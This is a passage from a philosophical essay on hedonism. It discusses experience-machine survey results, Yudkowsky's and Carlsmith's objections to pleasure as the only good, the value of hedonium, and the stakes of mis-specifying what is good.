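Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine. He changed the original story in stages. Removing distractions lowered support for reality by 16 percentage points, then choosing for a stranger and giving her a past in the machine each lowered it by another 12. In the final version, 55 per cent chose the machine.

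Relationships seem to explain much of what remains. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, Weijers (2018) reports that 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. He thought so high a figure weakened the use of the machine as an argument against hedonism. The figure was 68 per cent among 101 others, who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines. Weijers took the increase to show that reality is much less attractive without one's family. But the increase doesn't help hedonism, because the machine offered everyone enjoyable, convincing copies of their families, and more people accepted the copies once the real people had gone. This suggests that some of those who refused wanted the real people, not just the pleasure of their company.

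In *Nozick’s experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that would make people feel better without changing their perception of the world. The share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Some may have found a pill less frightening than a machine, but the result also makes sense if people object more to losing touch with their surroundings than to artificial pleasure.

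Other philosophers have avoided asking whether to plug in. Roger Crisp compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and in the other she only seems to. Prudential hedonists must say that both lives are equally good for her. When Rowland asked people in 2017 which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, over 90 per cent picked the one in touch with reality.

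This number is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that reality matters should still choose the real life if it is just as pleasant. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real novelist benefits other people, so readers may be reacting to the moral value of her life rather than to how good it is for her. We could test this by making her discoveries useless to everyone else. I expect many people would still prefer the real life, but fewer than 90 per cent if they could answer that it made no difference.

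### What people do things for

In his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Stock replied that the pill would be far more fun than doing the research. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, so he said he would make sure never to take one. Each man's attitude surprised the other.

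The essay is mainly about the difference between what an action causes and what a person does it for. If Yudkowsky gets a headache while writing and takes an ibuprofen, the pain goes away. He values that relief for its own sake, but he may also have taken the pill so that he could finish writing. Similarly, a scientist who enjoys a discovery might have worked for years mainly to find out the truth. People nearly always get some satisfaction from reaching their goals, so we can't infer the goals from the satisfaction alone. Yudkowsky argues that reducing all value to happiness would require showing that happiness is the *only* consequence that matters in every decision, not just the most important one.

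Yudkowsky doesn't think that discoveries or works of art have value if nobody experiences them, as when a screensaver makes beautiful pictures in a locked room. For full value, he wants both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. His view is therefore closer to hedonism than his essay's title suggests, and it resembles Sumner's claim that nothing benefits people unless it affects their experience. But Yudkowsky also cares about how an experience comes about. He would object to a hidden puppet master arranging people's lives, even if they felt the same and never found out. He wouldn't enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that he had entered it.

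One reader commented that if Yudkowsky values discovery, it must be because valuing it makes him happy, and that happiness is by convention the final reason for any action. Yudkowsky refuses a pill that he agrees might make him feel better, so the reader's claim holds only if "happiness" includes whatever he ends up choosing. The word would then no longer refer to a particular feeling, so a researcher could never find happiness in the brain and increase it.

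A hedonist could argue more plausibly that the thought of the pill upsets Yudkowsky now, and that he turns it down to avoid this discomfort. Matthew Silverstein has made a similar argument about people who refuse the experience machine. Such feelings probably influence some answers, just as dread leads people to put off going to the dentist. They are less likely to explain every refusal, since a person can dread the dentist and still think she ought to go. Yudkowsky has thought about the pill at some length and hasn't changed his mind.

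### Carlsmith's objection and the hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept this description of Yudkowsky's values and still say that he is wrong to have them. Sinhababu would say that the belief that discovery is valuable comes from an unreliable source, unlike the belief that pleasure is good. Carlsmith denies that pleasure has this advantage. He grants that people are unusually sure that pleasure is good, and even surer that pain is bad, but they can be just as certain about other moral matters.

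Carlsmith's example is Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family who is close to a Nobel Prize-winning theory. She has signed a notarized statement forbidding anyone to put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway, leaving a lifelike doll in her place so that her family never notices. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain. Wendell, who lives across the street and can see through walls, is certain that Allan has wronged her. He is also certain that the pleasure of his own hot bath is good. Carlsmith asks why Wendell should give up one of these beliefs and keep the other.

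Hedonists answer that Wendell is directly aware of his pleasure, as he is of the brightness of yellow, whereas he can only judge what happened to Phoebe from outside. Carlsmith is willing to assume that people have this kind of awareness. But he thinks Wendell learns from it only that the bath *feels* good, not whether anyone ought to promote the feeling. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is really good or bad, could enjoy the same bath, agree that it felt wonderful, and deny that this gave anyone a reason to run another.

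If goodness is something over and above the natural world, Wendell can't tell from his feelings whether it belongs to pleasure or to eating bricks, because he would feel the same in his bath and hold the same beliefs about it either way. A hedonist could say that Wendell has a special power of moral intuition, but then Wendell could use the same power to see that Allan was wrong. If goodness is instead an ordinary natural property, it is no great mystery how people could know of it. But somebody has to show that the property is pleasantness, and Wendell can't learn this by paying attention to his bath. Carlsmith thinks Rawlette's argument depends almost entirely on her definition of goodness.

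Sinhababu replies to this kind of objection that if goodness and pleasure are identical, a person who detects pleasure has detected goodness, even if she doesn't realise it. The Romans, for example, detected H₂O whenever they found water, though they knew nothing about hydrogen. This is a good answer to the nihilist's distinction between feeling good and being good, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. But the Romans didn't learn from their experience of water that it was H₂O, and chemists had to establish that by other means. Sinhababu relies on the Universality Argument to establish that pleasure is goodness, so his reply depends on that argument, whose standard of accuracy is doubtful.

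Rawlette could reply that the nihilist is confused about words and has already admitted that the bath is good in itself. Neither can easily persuade the other, since they disagree about what "good" means. Carlsmith's objection seems right to me, but it doesn't refute hedonism, and he says there are other interesting arguments for it. A hedonist can still appeal to its simplicity, for example, or argue that people misjudge strange cases like Phoebe's. But she can't dismiss Wendell's belief on the grounds that her own comes from a uniquely trustworthy source.

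### The worth of hedonium

Even if pleasure isn't the only good, a universe full of hedonium could be worth a great deal. People who find the idea repulsive often imagine grey sludge, or a rat twitching at the end of a wire. Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, thinks this contempt is foolish. He writes that the best possible pleasure would seem, to anyone who could experience it, "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". Hedonium might look dull from outside, but a woman listening to her favourite music with her eyes shut can also look dull while enjoying herself.

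An older objection is that such pleasure would need hardly any mind. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus to imagine a life of perfect pleasure with the mental life of an oyster. Protarchus is so dismayed that he gives up his hedonism. Socrates argues that the oyster couldn't appreciate its pleasure. One reply, given in the encyclopedia's entry on hedonism, is that pleasure has to be conscious to count, so hedonium would need whatever consciousness requires. If pleasantness is like loudness, as Kagan suggests, hedonium would also need some other experience that is pleasant, and its designers would have to choose that experience.

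Carlsmith's description doesn't imply that hedonium would contain any real victories, or anyone to love. A hedonist wouldn't mind if these were missing. Yudkowsky would, although he could consistently prefer hedonium to empty space. Much of the opposition to hedonium may be opposition to what it would replace. Someone who would fight to stop the Earth from being turned into hedonium might not object to a little of it on a dead planet.

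### What each answer would change

If pleasure is the only good, the most important mistakes are those about pleasure. Hedonists disagree about how to value it. Bentham thought the pleasure of push-pin, a parlour game, was as valuable as an equal amount of pleasure from poetry. Mill thought the pleasures of the mind were of a higher quality. A machine built to Bentham's specification might fill the world with intense, simple pleasures, and if Mill is right, it could waste most of the value available. It would do even worse if it produced wanting instead of liking, or a brain process that nobody felt. Someone sure of hedonism should therefore put most of her effort into learning what pleasure is and how to compare pleasures.

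She would still have good reasons to leave Phoebe alone. Rawlette points out that people in experience machines can't help others or protect themselves if something goes wrong, and everyone would be anxious with neighbours like Allan. But these reasons weaken as the machine becomes safer and the kidnapping harder to detect. With a perfect machine and perfect secrecy, a hedonist would have to conclude that Allan had done Phoebe a favour.

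If pleasure is one good among several, even a perfect specification of it leaves out other things that matter, and the harm depends on how far anyone pursues it. A hospital can treat a patient's pain without settling whether pleasure is the only good, because she rarely has to give up her friends or her freedom for the treatment. Johannes's idea of painlessly replacing all humans with happier beings does depend on the answer. A hedonist could call it a great success if the new beings really were happier. But if friendship, knowledge and people's control over their own lives also matter, it could be one of the worst things anyone had ever done, and nobody could detect the mistake by measuring happiness.
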